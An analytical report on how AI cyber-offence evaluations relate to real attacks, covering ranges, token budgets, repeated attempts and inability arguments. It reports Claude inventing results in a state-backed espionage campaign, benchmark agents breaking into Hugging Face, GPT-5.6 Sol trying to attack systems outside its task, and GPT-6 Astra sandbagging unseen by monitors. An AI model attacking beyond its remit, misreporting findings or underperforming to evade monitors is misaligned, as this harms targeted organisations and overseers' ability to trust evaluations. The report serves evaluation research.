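Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real campaign in which a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The group got into only a handful of them, or about 10% to 17% if a handful means three to five.

During the campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. Lin and colleagues measured the same weakness, and it slowed the attackers because they had to check Claude's claims.

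Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Security specialists have doubted this figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much the model could have done alone, because the few decisions people made may have mattered most.

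Range results from the time would have made this campaign seem less dangerous than it was. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, so no model available to the attackers in 2025 could finish even a weakly defended range alone. The attackers didn't need a model that could, because people could take over where it got stuck, and with 30 targets the campaign could succeed even if most of the attacks failed.

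The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's benchmark run in July 2026 used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. The company's security team and AI agents detected and stopped them. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges also apply in real settings, but did not separate the two models' contributions.

That was the most serious of several cases. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed login details. A model that fails on Zero Energy, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may therefore still get into real systems that are easier to enter.

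These accidents can't provide a success rate, because nobody has counted the real systems that models tried and failed to enter. According to Martin, software makers were issuing patches at record rates by late September, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Attackers may lack access to the strongest models, or may not need them yet.

### Which features of a range have been checked?

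The live evidence supports some features of AISI's ranges better than others.

| Feature | On the ranges | Evidence from live networks |
|---|---|---|
| A long attack across many machines | The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Partly checked: ARTEMIS worked for hours on a large network, and agents compromised Hugging Face |
| A way in exists | Planted in The Last Ones, not in Zero Energy | Partly checked: all ten professionals found a critical flaw at the university |
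| A clear signal of success | A fixed objective in both | Checked, and unrealistic: a third of the agents' reports at the university were false |
| Automated protection | Endpoint protection in Zero Energy | Not properly checked: university staff approved actions they would have blocked |
| Cloud services and ordinary users | Absent from Zero Energy | No controlled comparison |
| Defenders who respond | Absent from both | No controlled comparison: Hugging Face's defenders stopped one attack |

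Gains on Irregular's long CyScenarioBench scenarios roughly matched gains on FrontierCyber, but this doesn't fill these gaps, because Irregular sets up FrontierCyber's systems for testing and no company depends on them. AISI also hasn't published results on The Last Ones for any of the models in the university study. Running current models on both would be an obvious next step, and Lin and colleagues suggest building copies of real environments so that researchers can repeat such tests.

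#### Active defence

Defenders could change the ranking of models as well as their success rates. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Suppose that a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. For an attack of median length, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish with probability

0.95^15.4 ≈ 0.45,

and GPT-6 Astra with probability

0.95^42.6 ≈ 0.11.

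Two models that tie on an undefended range would then differ fourfold. The 5% is an illustration, and the true figure depends on how much suspicious activity each model causes. A model that runs many experiments on hardened services may be easy to notice. It might draw less attention if AISI told it to avoid detection, but the published runs did not reward caution or penalize a lack of it.

The limited evidence on stealth doesn't suggest that it improves along with other cyber skills. GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy on every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but Astra did barely better than Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks. The evasion tasks are short and artificial, so they can't show how either model would fare against a security team.

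The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can stop such an attack, but perhaps only after the intruder has got in. One case isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, a range with a fixed team of defenders could become outdated almost as quickly as one with none.

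Testers could study detection without letting defenders interfere with a run. They could record every alert on a range like Zero Energy, mix in alerts from an ordinary working day, and ask experienced defenders when they would have stepped in, without telling them which alerts came from the agent. The added alerts would make the test more realistic, since real security teams miss intruders partly because they see so many harmless warnings. The defenders' answers would show how far each run would have got before someone intervened. Only a live exercise can test how the agent would adapt once defenders responded.

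## Can low test scores show that a model is unable to attack real targets?

A low score can show that a model is unable to attack real targets if the test was easier than the attacks of concern and the model had every chance to pass it. These conditions can hold when a weak model fails elementary tasks. But the strongest models of 2026 fail only hard tests, often under time or token limits that a real attacker could remove.

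*Safety Cases* and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) both use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. A model that refuses to attack may still be able to, so refusal alone doesn't establish inability.

### What the argument assumes

Inferring inability from a low score works only if three things are true:

- The test is no harder than the real task.
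- The testers tried the model at full strength.
- Nobody could use the model to cause the harm in a way that avoids the tested skill.

A CTF task has a guaranteed flaw, a clear success signal and no defenders, which make it easier than a real attack. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't attack real targets, though the same features make a high score weaker evidence that it can. A model that can't break into an application when it knows there is a flaw probably couldn't do so without knowing.

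Some tests are harder than the easiest real attacks. A puzzle may require expert cryptography, while an attacker can look for a company that never changed a default password. A test can also distract a model from bugs it could exploit. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained at least partial control in 4.4% of attempts, which rose to 12.0% when Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs (*Section 3*). Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised those bugs as the most promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored more widely once they were gone.

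Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks a model does badly on. They suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks and measuring how well people of different skill levels do on the same ones.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest of the other routes to harm first. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones either. This fails if the evaluators overlook an easy route, perhaps because governments keep it secret or because AI makes a new kind of attack possible. For new attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model. They acknowledge that the harm could come too quickly for this to work. A developer also can't effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public.

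#### Refusals and deliberate failure

A model can fail because it refuses the task or because safety filters block it. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. With the filters off, it built 120 exploits. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

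A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when testers told it to try. That result doesn't show that Astra has sandbagged unprompted in a cyber test. Fine-tuning a model on successful solutions may bring out hidden abilities, though Goemans and colleagues note that this can fail if the examples are poor.

They also want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and scaffold until further work brings little gain. A government with a private collection of vulnerabilities might still get more out of the model than the testers did. A low pass mark leaves some margin for this.

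### Tokens and time

Most tests stop the agent after a fixed number of tokens, minutes or dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says these limits used to matter little, because older models soon got stuck anyway. AISI and Irregular found that models from about November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

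Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who saw only the 5% result might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

Cost is a weak reason for testing a model with a small token budget. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although the total grows when testers repeat many tasks several times.

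AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token limit affects a model's time horizon, which here means the length, in human working time, of tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI.

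A small token budget can make a capable model fail, especially on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this gain.

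#### When more effort stops helping

A low score is better evidence of inability if it has stopped rising with larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that all ten models it covered were still improving on AISI's CTF tasks at 50 million tokens. But on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off within the token budgets tested, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

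The paper counted a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that minimum rate, gaining five points would take 100,000 times as many tokens. Some of the scores counted as improving may therefore be flat for practical purposes.

In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks under the two-hour limit, and Mythos Preview on 24%, so those failures are weak evidence that the models lacked the skill. In the six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 built almost all of its exploits in the first 30 minutes, so its failures are more likely to reflect a lack of skill, at least with the scaffold it had.

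Across all of their experiments, Wang and colleagues' agents exploited 239 different flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 157 in its two-hour runs, so at least 82 of its failures were on flaws that an agent could exploit. Many of the other flaws it failed on may have been impossible to exploit.

The scaffold must also let the model use a large budget. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs often depend on compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2-Codex's record CTF result to compaction. If a tester leaves out compaction, scores may level off because of the scaffold rather than the model.

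### Repeated attempts

If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose p is 5%. A tester who makes five attempts will see at least one success with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

and will see only failures 77% of the time. An attacker who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

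1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Five failures are therefore quite compatible with a model that would eventually succeed. ExploitGym's main results come from only one attempt per task.

In practice, attempts often aren't independent. A model may miss the same clue every time, and a fault in the test can spoil every run. The chance of success also varies between tasks, so putting an average score into the formula can be badly misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench on the first attempt. With the same independent chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so it must have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly.

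On a live network, an early attempt can also alert defenders, who may then block the route. That lowers the attacker's chance of success on that network, though an attacker who tries many networks may need only a low success rate on each.

Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. Successful runs of The Last Ones have needed 30 million tokens, so a single attempt with that many might succeed, while ten attempts with 3 million each would all stop far short of that number.

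### OpenAI's thresholds and decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability by what a model could do to real targets. A model is High if it can automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. A model is Critical if it can attack hardened targets without human help. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra this rating. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

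OpenAI starts with automated proxy tests that have preset warning scores when deciding whether a model has reached its High or Critical level. If the model scores below them, an internal advisory group may conclude that it has reached neither level and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for closer study, such as tests by human experts.

The framework also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from a low score that a model can't attack real targets only if the warning scores are low enough to allow for better scaffolds and larger budgets later.

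For a long time, OpenAI's automated cyber tests were CTF tasks, CVE-Bench and cyber ranges. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that the CTF score rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Part of the rise may come from better use of long runs. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the growth in cyber capability to models working longer on their own. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction for long runs.

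GPT-5's 27% score would have been a poor reason to dismiss its ability to attack real targets. In 2025, it found 22 previously unknown flaws in CyberGym's open search and, with the ARTEMIS scaffold, finished ahead of several professionals on the university network. Neither result proves that it could attack a hardened target, so it may still have been below the High threshold.

| When | Model | Evidence | OpenAI's judgement |
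|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% on CTF tasks | Not High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Record CTF score; 87% on CVE-Bench | Not High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | No definitive evidence of High capability | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Further tests, including expert-led ones | Critical |

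OpenAI still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High, despite its scores, but it had begun planning as though each new model might be High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) introduced the first model it treated that way. OpenAI now wanted evidence that a model wasn't dangerous, rather than evidence that it was. The old tests could no longer provide this, because showing that a model is incapable depends on its failures, and a model that scores 87% has few.

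In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had not yet concluded that Astra had Critical capability but could not rule it out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

#### The expert tests of Astra

OpenAI then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

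Astra had a working chain of browser exploits after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI cited these attacks when it classed Astra as Critical.

The browser result also shows that a test with a time limit can miss successes that take longer. If the experts had stopped after two hours, as ExploitGym does, they would have recorded a failure.

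Irregular tested Astra without internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Astra could attack the hardened browser and operating system, so Irregular's result did not prove that it was unable to attack hardened software.

### Anthropic after Cybench

When Cybench became too easy, Anthropic relied more on CyberGym, the Firefox experiment and ranges run by outside testers. Mythos Preview still failed to complete an industrial range, and it found no new exploit in a well-configured sandbox with current updates.

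Results were still improving with larger token limits, so Anthropic regarded them as a lower bound and did not treat these failures as proof that the model was safe to release widely. It gave access only to vetted partners.

Anthropic ran its own benchmarks at the default effort setting with extended thinking off, though the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. These settings would seriously weaken a claim that the model couldn't attack real targets, but they matter much less here because the model had already shown dangerous abilities.

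A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, the AISI industrial range that the earlier version had failed. A failed test applies only to the version tested, and developers may keep training a model after outside testing ends.

### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, yet it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had used the failed runs to declare Sol safe, since AISI published them months after the break-in and OpenAI already classed the model as High. But a developer who relied on such a result could wrongly conclude that a model is unable to attack real targets.

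In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman writes that the break-in showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online.

The comparison is complicated because a stronger, unreleased model also took part in the Hugging Face attack, so Sol may have handled only the easier steps. The targets were also very different. On Zero Energy, Sol had to take over one particular hardened domain without internet access, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face could break in by any means they found, including a leaked password.

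OpenAI later tested Sol by itself in a simulation of the benchmark, with decoy systems that it was not supposed to attack. Without safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. This shows that Sol would sometimes try to attack systems outside its task, but not how often it would have succeeded against a real company.

The Hugging Face case shows that a model like Sol can take part in a successful attack on a real company, even if Sol can't take over a network like Zero Energy within AISI's budget.

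### Failing elementary tasks

The best case for an inability argument is a model that fails elementary tasks at full effort. Suppose testers give a model 100 beginner puzzles and tell it where each flaw is. They use a good scaffold and a generous budget, and they make sure the model isn't refusing. It solves none. If its true success rate on such puzzles were 3%, it would fail all 100 only about one time in 20, because

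0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The model's success rate is therefore probably below 3%, if the attempts are independent. To carry out nearly any attack alone, the model would need the same basic skills, such as reading a program's output and correcting a failed command. It would also have to find the flaw.

Low scores can show this only if the puzzles cover the easiest real attacks. AISI says the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, yet in the same period GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions. An elementary test should therefore include some well-documented flaws in real software. Even a model that failed every task might still help attackers in other ways, such as by writing deceptive emails to steal passwords.

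The leading models now pass elementary tests, so their developers can't use low scores on those tests to argue that the models are unable to attack real targets. The closest alternative is a low score on a hard test that no longer improves with extra effort, as with Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. That is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't build most of the test's exploits alone. But it had already found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source software, and a skilled attacker could have built exploits for some of them.
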